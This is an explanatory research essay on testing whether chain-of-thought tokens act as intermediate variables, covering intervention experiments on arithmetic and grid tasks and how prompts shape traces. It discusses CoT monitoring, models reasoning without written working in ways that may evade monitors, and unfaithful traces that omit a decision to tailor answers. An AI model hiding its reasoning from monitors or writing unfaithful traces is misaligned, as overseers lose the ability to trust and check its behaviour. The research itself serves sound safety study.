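# Finding which chain-of-thought tokens a language model uses as intermediate variables in open-ended tasks

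## What it means for a reasoning token to act as a variable

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Since the early 2020s, people have had these models write out their working before they answer, at first by asking for it in the prompt and later by training models to do it unasked. This working is usually called a chain of thought, or a *trace* for short. Traces raise accuracy on many tasks, especially those that take several steps. They also look like explanations, in which one sentence recalls a fact, another draws a consequence from it, and a conclusion follows.

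Reading a chain of thought does not show how far the answer depends on its sentences. Some tokens hold a value that later computation uses, as a variable does in a computer program, while others could change without affecting the answer. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, showed variable-like behaviour in arithmetic and dynamic programming, and noted that such tokens are harder to identify in general tasks. For example, a trace about whether a guest would take offence has no intermediate numbers to examine.

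This matters in practice because people oversee AI systems partly by reading their traces. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued for automated monitors that read a trace and flag signs of misbehaviour, and called for tests of whether the trace influences the output at all. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that it is now typical to use one AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning text. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening. Traces also cost money, since every token takes another run of the model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*,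 pruned the steps their test marked as unnecessary. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, one version of the method cut the average trace from 474 tokens to 216 while accuracy rose from 83.2% to 88.0%. The procedure takes the correct answer as an input, so the 88.0% is the accuracy with edited traces, not that of a model working alone.

### Writing, rereading and hidden states

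Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the writing of a trace into one line. If S₀ is the question and M is the model, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means appending. Each run starts from the text so far and adds one token to it. Working systems do keep a store of earlier calculations, the key-value cache, but this only saves time: the model would arrive at the same numbers by going over the text again.

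Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer computes a vector, the *hidden state*, from the hidden states that the layer below computed at that token and at earlier ones. Information therefore moves up the stack and forward along the text. It can return to the bottom only through the next token, which is determined at the top of the stack and enters at the bottom on the next run.

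A model has a fixed number of layers, so in one forward pass it can carry out only a limited number of operations that each depend on the last. A longer sequence has to pass through written tokens, which is why Korbak and colleagues describe the trace as working memory. On a task with enough serial steps, some tokens in the trace must therefore carry intermediate results, but their argument doesn't show which tokens these are or that a person can understand them. Many commonsense questions probably need few serial steps. A model may still write a trace for them because of what Korbak and colleagues call propensity, a tendency to think out loud even when it doesn't need to.

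The hidden state at a token can reflect everything before it, so it can hold information that the word itself does not express. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau and Merrill (2024) trained transformers to solve two algorithmic problems using a string of dots in place of a reasoning trace. Transformers could not solve the same problems when they had to answer immediately. Learning to use the dots required specific and dense supervision, and for a while the effect seemed limited to small models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) documents gains from meaningless filler in large pretrained models that were not trained to use it, so a position in the text can apparently contribute to the computation even when the word there does not.

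### Variables and the bypass path

An *intermediate variable* is a part of the trace whose content the model uses in later computation, so that changing the content predictably changes what follows. This definition relies on the idea of an *intervention*, a deliberate change made to see its effect on what comes later.

Suppose a model is asked when Mia should leave home for a six o'clock evening flight if the airport is an hour's drive away. Its trace states that airlines ask passengers to arrive two hours early, so Mia should reach the airport at four o'clock and leave home at three. A researcher changes "two hours" to "three hours" and has the model rewrite everything after that point. Before looking at the result, the researcher records two o'clock as the *predicted target*, the specific new answer that should appear if the model uses the changed content. If the model answers two o'clock,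 later computation very likely used the edited number. If it still answers three o'clock, the answer probably came from what the model had already stored about airports. An answer of noon would show only that the edit had disrupted something.

Observing traces cannot replace this. A model that knows a subject well tends to write true sentences and give correct answers, so the two are correlated even when neither affects the other.

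In causal analysis, a mediator is something that passes an effect from one thing to another. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, gives the example of vitamin C, through which sailors' food affects scurvy. If we hold a sailor's vitamin C fixed and change the food, any resulting change in scurvy is a direct effect of the food. Holding vitamin C fixed is different from selecting sailors who happen to have the same level, and confusing the two can reverse the conclusion.

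In a language model, the question can affect the answer by the mediated route, through the trace (question → trace → answer). It can also affect the answer directly (question → answer), and this *bypass path* does not depend on the content of the trace. The bypass path is always available because the question stays in the text and the final run can use it.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, measured both routes by swapping traces between questions. One of their pairs asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and whether he is similar to the god Neptune. Write Y₀₀ for the answer to the Vulcan question with its own trace, Y₀₁ for the answer to the Vulcan question with the Neptune trace, and Y₁₀ for the answer to the Neptune question with the Vulcan trace. Scoring the answers for correctness and averaging over many pairs gives

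indirect effect = E[Y₀₀ − Y₀₁]  
direct effect = E[Y₀₀ − Y₁₀]

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require unstated background facts, GPT-4 had an indirect effect of 40.0 percentage points and a direct effect of 22.2. GPT-4 is an old model, and these figures are interesting mainly because they show the question affecting the answer directly and through the trace at the same time. The swap is also a crude test, because a model is not obviously wrong to ignore a trace about Neptune when the question is about Vulcan. Changing one fact inside the right trace is a cleaner test.

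The balance between the paths varies with the model and the task. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, sorted the possibilities into four structures:

- a chain, where the trace determines the answer and the instruction has no direct influence
- a common cause, where the instruction drives both trace and answer, and the trace merely explains an answer that the model reached otherwise
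- full connection, where both instruction and trace affect the answer
- isolation, where changing either leaves the answer alone

Isolation usually still means bypass in the sense used here, because the question may determine the answer. The interventions on the instruction reword it or add a misleading hint, but they leave the question in place.

*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao et al., 2025) applied the scheme to newer models by putting random content into parts of the trace. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication, but only from 99.8% to 99.4% on addition. On LogiQA, a set of verbal reasoning questions from exams, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 68.3% for GPT-4 and from 80.7% to 74.0% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

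DeepSeek-R1 writes a long stretch of thinking, then a tidier set of steps, then the answer. When Fu and colleagues randomised the thinking but held the steps fixed, the answers hardly changed. This doesn't show that the thinking has no effect on the answer, because holding the steps fixed blocked the most natural route for such an effect.

A model can bypass its written reasoning only to the extent that it can solve the problem without writing, and that ability is growing. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AI Security Institute's tests, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) linked better unwritten reasoning to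 stronger next-token prediction and to some architecture changes. A model that can solve a problem without a written trace may still use the trace when there is one.

Researchers can also look for the bypass inside the model. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) overwrote the hidden states at trace tokens with hidden states from a run that had no trace. They then compared the damage to the answer with the damage from overwriting random other positions. On StrategyQA, the small model Qwen3-4B showed on average no effect specific to the trace at any layer. They caution that later tokens may already have copied the content at a lower layer, in which case overwriting the original positions at a higher layer comes too late to matter.

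### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Saying that a model "uses" a token can mean any of four things. The examples continue the case of Mia's flight, and their outcomes are invented.

- **The token carries information.** The trace mentions that Mia's suitcase is blue. A simple classifier recovers the colour from the hidden states, although a red suitcase would give the same departure time.
- **Later computation reads it.** A researcher changes "two hours" to "three hours". The next sentence now has Mia reaching the airport at three.
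- **The answer needs it.** A researcher removes the two-hour rule and keeps it from coming back. The model now allows only for the drive and answers five.
- **Its English meaning is what the computation uses.** "120 minutes" in place of "two hours" leaves the answer at three, and "three hours" moves it to two. A row of dots in the same place does not give three.

People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another. Recovering a value from hidden states shows that the value is present but little else, as the suitcase example illustrates. A model can also read a token without needing it. If the researcher only deletes the two-hour rule, the model may well supply the rule from memory and answer three, even though it would have followed an altered rule. A token can also be needed without meaning anything, as the dots in the filler experiments were.

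A monitor can fail to understand relevant information even when the trace contains it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes a trace that omits the relevant information from one that contains it in a form people and other models cannot easily understand. A monitor can also misjudge a clear trace, which is a separate problem.

A step is *necessary* if the answer is lost without it, and *sufficient* if it can produce the answer when its context is weakened, for instance when the other steps are removed. If Mia's trace states the two-hour rule twice, deleting either sentence leaves the answer unchanged, so neither is necessary, yet each may be sufficient. Yu and colleagues measure necessity as a probability. They take a trace that reached the right answer, replace one step with a corrupted version, have a model rewrite everything after it, and measure how often the new answer is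 wrong. In practice, they also require the new text to avoid the content of the original step. Otherwise the model could restate the missing fact one sentence later, and a fact the answer depends on would look unnecessary. They assess sufficiency for the whole trace, as the probability that using it would turn a wrong answer into a right one.

### State over Tokens

Levy and colleagues propose that reasoning tokens are *state*, the information a process must keep in order to continue. This describes what a trace is even if it is not reliably an explanation. They picture someone solving a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word before each reset. The board will fill up with what the person needs for the next round. It will not show sums done in the head, and an abbreviation may mean something only to the person who wrote it.

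Their more exact example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which a fixed formula gives each number from all the earlier ones. The program must write 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 before it can compute 42. It needs these numbers, but they don't explain the formula. If the program instead adds ten to every intermediate number it writes and subtracts ten whenever it reads one, it writes 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, and its final answer is still 42. An observer who reads the written numbers literally would then be wrong about every intermediate value.

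This shows that a model could use a private code of this kind, but Levy and colleagues ran no experiment to test whether real models do. They raise the hypothesis that training on huge amounts of human text inclines models to use words in roughly their ordinary sense, which Korbak and colleagues also expect of current systems. Levy and colleagues also state flatly that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation, but the studies they cite support only the milder claim that traces are not *reliably* faithful, and researchers still dispute how to score faithfulness.

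The state view also holds that altering the state will alter the course of the computation. That seems right for the text as a whole, but it is too strong for a single token. Changing the colour of Mia's suitcase in the text, for example, does not change the answer that she leaves at three. Calling the trace a state therefore does not specify which parts of it any later run uses.

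## Arithmetic and dynamic programming, where the variables are known

Long multiplication follows a standard procedure, so a researcher can list every value that a correct trace should contain and predict what should happen when one of them changes. Zhu and colleagues relied on this when they tested whether trace tokens behave like variables. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to multiply whole numbers and to find the best path through a grid. For most problem sizes, they generated 100,000 problems and kept a tenth for testing. The training traces for each task all followed one algorithm, so the model learned a single way of writing out its work, whereas a general-purpose model can use many.

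The multiplication traces use the method taught in school. To multiply 8493 by 7, the trace starts with 3 × 7 = 21, recording the digit 1 and a carry of 2. Next, 9 × 7 + 2 = 65, so it records the digit 5 and a carry of 6. Two more steps give 59451. When the second number has several digits, the trace repeats this for each digit and then adds the partial results.

In the grid task, a path starts at the top left, moves only right or down, and ends at the bottom right. The aim is to make the sum of the numbers along it as large as possible. Dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones, works out the best sum for reaching each cell in turn. If W(i, j) is the number in row i and column j, the best sum for that cell is

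S(i, j) = W(i, j) + max(S(i−1, j), S(i, j−1))

with only one predecessor to consider along the top row and the left column. The trace is simply the table of these sums, and its last entry is the answer. A small example:

```
grid         path sums
2  5  1       2   7   8
4  3  6       6  10  16
7  2  8      13  15  24
```

The centre sum is 3 plus the larger of 7 and 6, which makes 10. The best path has a total of 24.

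### What the trace had to contain

When Zhu and colleagues trained the model to answer directly, it began to struggle with multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger numbers. With chain-of-thought traces, it was nearly perfect. Direct answers also failed on the grid problems as the number of path sums grew.

They conclude that a trace is necessary for problems of this kind, but that depends on how the model learned. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer transformer that multiplies two four-digit numbers without writing any steps. Its training began with full traces and gradually shortened them from the left until only the question and the answer remained. This model reached 100% accuracy. A model of the same size trained only on questions and answers stayed below 1%, and a 12-layer version did no better.

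Bai and colleagues then looked for the missing steps inside the successful model. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero, and rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous column, each column of the product depends on

ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

The last digit of the running value ĉₖ goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry. Bai and colleagues could recover ĉₖ much more accurately from the successful model's hidden states than from the failed model's. In the successful model, the first layer computed products of digit pairs and stored them at earlier tokens, and the second layer retrieved them. The researchers also trained a model to do the task with no traces at all, by adding an objective that rewarded it for representing ĉₖ. A model can therefore multiply using intermediate values that don't appear in the text.

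Zhu and colleagues next removed the words from the multiplication traces, so that "3*8=24, digit 4, carry 2" became "3*8 4 2". Accuracy stayed about as high, and sometimes improved. They conclude that a trace mainly serves to store results. However, they trained a model on the shortened traces, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to multiply without the words, not that the model trained on full traces ignores them. The words are also less necessary in this task because the fixed order of the numbers already distinguishes a digit from a carry.

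They then replaced some of the written numbers with *latent tokens*, which pass a vector into the model where a word would normally go. In multiplication, one latent token holds the digit and the carry from one step. Its vector has ten entries for the digit and ten for the carry, with a 1 marking each value and zeros elsewhere. Partial results such as 59451 stay in ordinary digits. Accuracy was almost the same as with full traces, and slightly higher on five-digit by five-digit problems. On grids, where each latent token holds a whole path sum, accuracy fell by 9% at size 4×5.

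Zhu and colleagues suspected that the model could do only a limited amount of computation between one token and the next. To test this, they merged neighbouring latent tokens on 5×5 grids, which reduced a table of 25 tokens to nine. A merged trace omits some path sums, so getting from one token to the next could take three compare-and-add operations instead of one. Levy and colleagues imagine a similar Catalan program, which writes only every second number and recomputes the ones in between.

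They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a value from a hidden state, at each layer to predict the latent token that the model was about to produce. The probes never recovered a complete value in early layers, and their accuracy rose quickly around layer 20, with or without merging. Merging made little difference to accuracy on values of one or two digits but brought it close to zero for larger ones. The model seems to determine the next value in the later layers, and to fail when a single step requires too much computation. Probes can also help determine when a model arrives at arithmetic sub-answers, the subject of *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026).

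### Changing one value

To test whether the model uses the values it writes, Zhu and colleagues edited its traces for four-digit multiplications and 4×4 grids. They replaced one number with a random number of the same length, keeping the first digit if the number had more than one. They then deleted everything after the change and had the model write the rest. They predicted the result by simulating the algorithm from the changed value onward, and an intervention succeeded if the model's output matched this prediction.

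In the example of 8493 × 7, they changed the first carry from 2 to 4. The next column then comes to 67 instead of 65, which changes the product from 59451 to 59471. The model wrote 59471, so it used the altered carry rather than recomputing the correct one from the question.

The output matched the simulation for 7,383 of 9,999 edits to multiplication traces, or about 74%. This average combines edits to a digit or a carry early in the work with edits to the number on the last line of the trace, which the model only has to copy. The success rate on grids was higher. Zhu and colleagues sorted the 2,616 multiplication failures as follows.

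| Type of error | What happened | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The model skipped the written digits on an easy multiplication, usually by 0 or 1 | 1,291 |
| Addition | The model added up the partial results incorrectly | 767 |
| Reconstruction | A partial result conflicted with the digits above it | 496 |
| Copying | A partial result did not appear correctly in the addition | 6 |
| Other | | 56 |

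Shortcuts account for nearly half of the failures. In one trace, the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000, and Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as it should, but the model then wrote the partial result as 7,967,000 instead of 8,057,000. It had apparently learned to copy the number when multiplying by 1 rather than collect the digits one by one. Whether the model "used" the carry therefore depends on which later text one looks at.

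An addition error is weaker evidence that the model did not read a value, since it may have read the altered number and then added wrongly. The model rarely made such mistakes on unedited problems, but the edits may have produced sums unlike those in its training data.

The small grid above shows a different reason an edit can have no visible effect. If the centre value changes from 10 to 19, the cell to its right becomes 25, the bottom row becomes 13, 21 and 33, and the answer must change from 24 to 33. A model that still answers 24 has not followed the written table.

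Changing the third value of the first row from 8 to 9 instead leaves the answer at 24. Only the cell below depends on this value, and that cell is computed from the larger of it and the centre value. The centre value is 10, so the cell stays at 16. A correct program still reads the 9, because it has to compare it with 10, but a model that ignored the top right corner would give the same answer. An unchanged answer therefore does not prove that a value went unread.

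A larger change would separate the two. If the 8 becomes 12, the cell below should become 18 and the answer 26. But a rule that keeps the number of digits the same doesn't allow this change, because an 8 can become at most a 9.

The values a model writes before the answer can also show whether it used a changed token. Changing the 13 in the bottom left corner to 14 raises the next value from 15 to 16, so the model used the 14. The answer alone would not show this, because it remains 24: the last cell already had a 16 above it and now has one to its left as well.

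Changing a randomly chosen one of the nine sums under the same rule leaves the correct answer at 24 about a third of the time. These edits affect the success rate on grids, because they apparently count as successes even if the model never reads the changed value. Zhu and colleagues don't say how many there are. It would be better to leave them out, or at least to report them separately.

### From stepwise to skip-step reasoning

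When the model copies 7967 instead of collecting its digits, it takes the bypass path from question to answer for one small part of the problem. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, investigated how a model could come to do this for a whole task. They trained small transformers from scratch on two million chains of the form

a × b − c → d − c → answer

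where d stands for the product of a and b. All the arithmetic is modulo 97, which means that only the remainder after division by 97 counts. For instance, 2 × 9 − 19 leads to 18 − 19, and then to 96.

Call the question e₁ and the written step e₂. Let f(e₁) be the correct result of the question and f₂(e₂) the correct result of the step. Wang and colleagues define two extreme ways of answering:

- stepwise reasoning, where the answer is f₂(e₂) whatever the question is
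- skip-step reasoning, where the answer is f(e₁) whatever the step is

Stepwise and skip-step models give the same answer when the chain is correct, but different answers when it is edited. If 18 is changed to 30 in the example, a stepwise model outputs 11 and a skip-step model still outputs 96.

The training chains contained deliberate errors. In some, a random number replaced a or b in the question, and in others one replaced d in the step. The final answer always came from the uncorrupted question. When the steps contained few errors, the models learned stepwise reasoning. Beyond a critical error rate, which depended on how noisy the questions were, edits to the step suddenly stopped having much effect.

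The models also learned to work stepwise when the data had no errors, even though skipping the step would have been just as accurate. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since the step takes one operation to evaluate and the question takes two. Consistent with this, models tolerated more errors in the steps when the questions were harder. When the researchers swapped the positions of the question and the step in error-free data, the models still relied on the simpler expression, so the order of the text was not the reason.

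The change could also happen during a single training run. In one of the main experiments, 1% of the questions and 10% of the steps contained errors. The model first learned the format, then learned to follow the written step, which gave an accuracy of about 90%, roughly the maximum possible when a tenth of the steps were wrong. In the mixed phase that followed, the model spread its probability almost evenly over all the possible answers when the question and the step disagreed, and accuracy stopped rising. Finally, the model learned to work from the question and ignore the written step, though it still wrote one, and this raised accuracy to about 99%.

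Wang and colleagues suggest that long training on written reasoning may have a similar effect on full-sized language models. Their experiment shows how this could happen, but I would not put much weight on the exact thresholds, which come from models with three to five layers and artificial errors. Models trained on different samples of the same kind of data changed at different times, and some ended in different phases. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning, which companies now widely use to train reasoning models.

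Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They changed the task to (a − b) × c, modulo 38, and compared problems in which c was 0, 2 or 19 with the full range of problems. They regard these multipliers as shortcuts to the answer, and by some measures the answer did depend less on the written step. But if c is 0, the correct answer is 0 whatever the step contains. If c is 19, changing the written value of a − b changes the correct answer only when the value goes from odd to even or back. A model that always computed its answer from the written step would therefore also look insensitive to that step on many of these problems. The 8 and the 9 in the grid presented the same difficulty, but the copying of 7967 did not, because the altered carry should have changed the result.

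### Other models, other complications

Zhu and colleagues tested one small model that they had trained on the exact procedure. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tried similar edits on GPT-OSS-20B, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, as it added three-digit numbers. A typical trace for 111 + 435 contains the steps 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546. Changing the 511 at the start of the second step to 611 should make that step give 641. Averaged over the tested steps, the model produced the predicted output only 39.3% of the time. Even when it just had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered one about half the time.

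One reason is that the model can detect the error in the edited text. When Kang and colleagues let it continue freely, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 continuations they labelled by hand. In these cases the final answer doesn't change, even though the model has clearly read the altered value.

Kang and colleagues also studied attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. For one of the addition steps, they forced the model to use attention patterns recorded on unedited problems, and the share of predicted outputs rose from 21.1% to 73.3%. With patterns recorded on other edited problems, the share was 14.7%. The edit itself appears to change how the model draws on the trace, so a failed edit may lead researchers to underestimate how much the model relies on that step when it is unedited.

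Known variables are also hard to control by changing a model's hidden states. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied carries in addition problems solved by Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. Probes recovered the carries from the model's hidden states. Dalton then copied hidden states between matched problems that differed in one carry, which should have changed only one digit of the answer. In 64 such pairs, the main version of this test never produced the complete predicted answer. A method that learned which part of the hidden state to swap produced it in 12.5% of cases. Dalton cautions that the tests may have targeted the wrong places, or that the model may not represent carries in the assumed form.

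The written carries gave a clearer result. Dalton found that blocking the model's attention to a sentence that applied a carry disrupted the later digits little more than blocking a random sentence did. Also blocking the sentence before it, where the trace had computed the carry, disrupted the model more than blocking random pairs did. The model could probably recover the carry from either sentence. However, blocking both also affected other digits, so the disruption was not specific to the carry.

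Finally, the model may not run the program that the researcher knows. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on artificial school maths problems for which software can check every step. On problems as hard as those in training, models trained on valid traces gave correct answers with valid traces almost every time. On the hardest problems, which went beyond the training range, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces were correct in form and arithmetic but computed a quantity from the wrong inputs. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between valid traces and correct solutions in models trained on the steps of an algorithm.

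Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces from unrelated problems. It never wrote a valid trace, yet it correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range. Most of this success came from short problems. On problems with fifteen operations, its accuracy was about 20%, not far above the 15% it would have got by always answering 0. On the short problems, at least, the model must have found the answer without the values that a correct trace would have supplied.

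### Three conditions that make this case easy

Multiplication and grid problems are still unusually convenient to study. A known program lists the values that should matter and the inputs each depends on. Each value has discrete alternatives, so a carry of 2 can be changed to 4 and the line still makes sense. Running the program from the changed value predicts the result of each edit, such as 33 instead of 24. Open-ended tasks, such as judging whether a guest would take offence, rarely have any of these properties.

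## How prompts shape the trace and the measured answer

Zhu and colleagues trained their model to write out its work in one fixed way. Open-ended tasks have no such standard, so the trace depends partly on how the researcher asks for it. Wording enters the measurement in three places, shown here for the question about Mia's flight:

- The *elicitation prompt* makes the model write out its reasoning, for example "Think about when Mia should leave before you answer."
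- The *format instruction* sets the layout of the trace, for example "Begin each line with 'Step k:', where k is the number of the step."
- The *answer cue* cuts the reasoning short and asks for a result. The researcher appends "The final result is" to some or all of the trace and records what the model writes next.

### Worked examples as an elicitation prompt

Before companies trained models to reason unasked, people usually elicited reasoning by prompting them with a few worked examples, each containing a question, some reasoning and an answer. The model then wrote reasoning and an answer for a new question. In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) changed one part of these examples at a time. Their main results come from Google's PaLM-62B, and they report that OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex behaved similarly. All three models are long out of date, so the numbers are mainly of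 historical interest.

They divided the reasoning into symbols, patterns and text, where text is everything that isn't a symbol or a pattern. One of their tasks was to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line." The example reasoning says that Murray is a basketball player and that being perfect from the line is part of basketball. The symbols are the player and the activity, and the pattern is the form of the argument, which connects each of them to a sport. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the symbols are numbers and the patterns are equations.

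| Reasoning shown in the examples | GSM8K | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| None, only answers | 10.11% | 71.08% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.37% | 93.67% |
| Placeholders for symbols | 25.70% | 92.11% |
| Unusual symbols | 28.20% | 79.72% |
| No consistent pattern | 21.46% | 79.01% |
| Pattern without text | 10.01% | 74.13% |
| Wrong pattern | 24.39% | 46.02% |
| Unusual word order | 23.22% | 68.26% |

Greek letters worked almost as well as numbers on GSM8K, and on the sports task the word "ACTIVITY" worked almost as well as a real activity. But when Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh replaced the player too, accuracy fell to 52.96%, close to chance. Invented names and activities, such as Adair Foster juggling paper cups, also removed most of the gain from reasoning. Deleting the symbols removed the gain on every task.

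They conclude that worked examples mostly show a model what kind of thing to write, and do little to teach it how to solve the problem. They also argue that plain text draws out commonsense knowledge. One of their questions asks how many legs 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds in a pet shop have in total. After ordinary examples, the model wrote that dogs and cats have four legs each and birds have two, and answered 48. After examples that contained only equations, it wrote 5 + 2 + 10 = 17.

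But the model also answered 17 after examples with text and no equations. The case therefore supports a narrower claim, that text and patterns together led the model to produce the leg counts. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also selected this case, along with others, because the model succeeded only with ordinary examples.

The sports task provides some broader evidence. When the model answered correctly only with the ordinary examples, the activity in the question had 68,000 Google results on average, compared with about 3.6 million when it answered correctly only with the examples without text. Full sentences may therefore help a model recall less common facts. I think this is only suggestive, since a few very common phrases can dominate an average of search counts.

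Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh altered the examples in the prompt but did not edit the model's own trace. Their results therefore show which examples lead to correct answers, but not which tokens in the trace the model used in later computation. A researcher could test that in the pet shop problem by changing "two legs" to "three legs" in the model's trace and checking whether the answer changes from 48 to 58.

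The elicitation prompt can still affect the result of such a test, since a step could influence the answer under one prompt but not under another. In one case, after examples without a consistent pattern, the model wrote that Robert Woods is a football player and that killing the powerplay is part of hockey, then answered that "Robert Woods killed the powerplay" is plausible. After ordinary examples, it wrote the same two facts, added "not football", and answered no.

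The prompt also affects how many steps there are to test. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh shortened the reasoning in their prompt examples, the models wrote about a third fewer tokens on average. GPT-3's accuracy on the sports task rose from 63.5% to 74.5% with the same example questions.

### Numbered steps

To delete a step, a researcher has to know where it begins and ends, and "Step k:" labels make the boundaries easy for a program to find. But the layout also affects what counts as one step. Suppose one step in Mia's trace says that airlines ask for two hours, so she should reach the airport at four. Deleting it removes both the rule and its result. If the model had put them in separate steps, deleting the rule would leave "four o'clock" in place, and the answer might not change. The rule would then look necessary only when it shares a step with its result.

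Numbering the steps can also lead a model to pad the list with steps such as "Step 1: Read the question carefully", which makes a larger share of the trace look decorative. Deleting a step leaves a gap in the numbering unless the researcher renumbers the later steps, and the model may react to the gap rather than to the missing content.

With a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1, an instruction about layout may affect only the numbered steps after the thinking, which the model writes when it has largely settled on an answer, so those steps may not be the main working. It would be safer to let the model write freely and split the trace into sentences afterwards, or to check that numbering doesn't change accuracy. Stronger instructions, such as telling the model to follow a checklist, make candidate variables easier to find but constrain the reasoning even more.

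### Forced answers

An answer cue gives a quick reading of what the model would answer at some point in its trace. However, this can differ from what it would conclude if it kept writing. Let q be the question, t the trace so far, c the cue and a a possible answer. The cue measures

P(a | q, t, c)

If the model continues instead, it writes some remaining text r before answering, and there are many texts it could write. The probability of ending at answer a is then

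P(a | q, t) = Σᵣ P(r | q, t) × P(a | q, t, r)

A forced answer can use only what the model can work out without writing more. The sum over possible continuations also reflects anything the model might still recall, calculate or correct as it writes. Resampling estimates this sum by having the model finish the trace many times.

Suppose the model has just written "Mia should reach the airport at four o'clock." If the researcher appends "The final result is", the model may well write "four o'clock", because that is the latest result in the text. Without the cue, it would have subtracted the hour's drive and answered three. A researcher who looked only at forced answers might conclude that the sentence about the drive changed the model's answer, when the model would have answered three all along. "Mia should leave home at" is a better cue because it specifies the right quantity.

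Forcing an answer can also make an edited step look more influential than it is. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, the model often corrected the altered value, but an answer cue placed straight after the edit prevents the model from doing so before it answers.

One simple check is to append the cue to the complete, unedited trace. The model should then give the same answer it gave without the cue. Another is to try several wordings of the cue, especially for yes-or-no questions, because some may make "yes" more likely whatever comes before them.

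### The answer without reasoning

Before changing any steps, a researcher should find out what the model answers with no trace. This *no-reasoning baseline* helps interpret an answer that stays the same after an edit. PaLM-62B answered 71.08% of the sports questions correctly without reasoning, but only 10.11% of the GSM8K problems. If deleting a step leaves a sports answer unchanged, the model may not have needed the trace. This explanation is much less likely for a GSM8K problem.

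The baseline is most useful for individual questions. On yes-or-no questions, an average accuracy of 71% could mean that the model knew the answer to about 42% and guessed the rest, getting half of those right (42 + 58/2 = 71). So a single correct answer without reasoning is weak evidence that the model can solve that question directly. Asking the question in several wordings, or looking at the probability of each answer, gives stronger evidence.

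The baseline also affects the choice of intervention. Suppose the model answers "two o'clock" to the question about Mia when it has no trace, and "three o'clock" when it reasons. If a researcher changes the two-hour rule to three hours, a model that uses the edited rule would answer two o'clock, but so would a model that ignores the trace and falls back on its direct answer. Changing the rule to four hours avoids this problem because the predicted answer becomes one o'clock. The researcher has to run the baseline first to know which edit to choose.

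There is no perfect way to run a baseline without the trace. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh removed the reasoning from the worked examples, so their baseline changes the prompt as well as removing the trace. Keeping the prompt and appending an answer cue to an empty trace avoids this problem, but a reasoning model may rarely have been trained on such input. A correct baseline answer also doesn't prove that the trace has no effect on the answer when it is present.

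### Where and how the model learns a preference

The way a prompt delivers information can also change how faithful the trace appears. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked models about contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompts also contained information about the user's views, which the researchers call a preference cue (unrelated to the answer cues above).

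The information was either part of the user's message or the same text returned by a software tool, as if an AI agent had looked it up. The text either summarized the user's preference directly or contained raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. The researchers ran 15 open-weight models on 5,000 of these prompts, along with 100 controls that gave no preference.

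Their measure of faithfulness is whether the trace explicitly records a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. Merely mentioning the preference is not enough. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those whose traces record the decision, then

unrecorded adoption = F × (1 − V)

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those have a trace that records the decision, then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of all answers follow the preference without a record of the decision in the trace.

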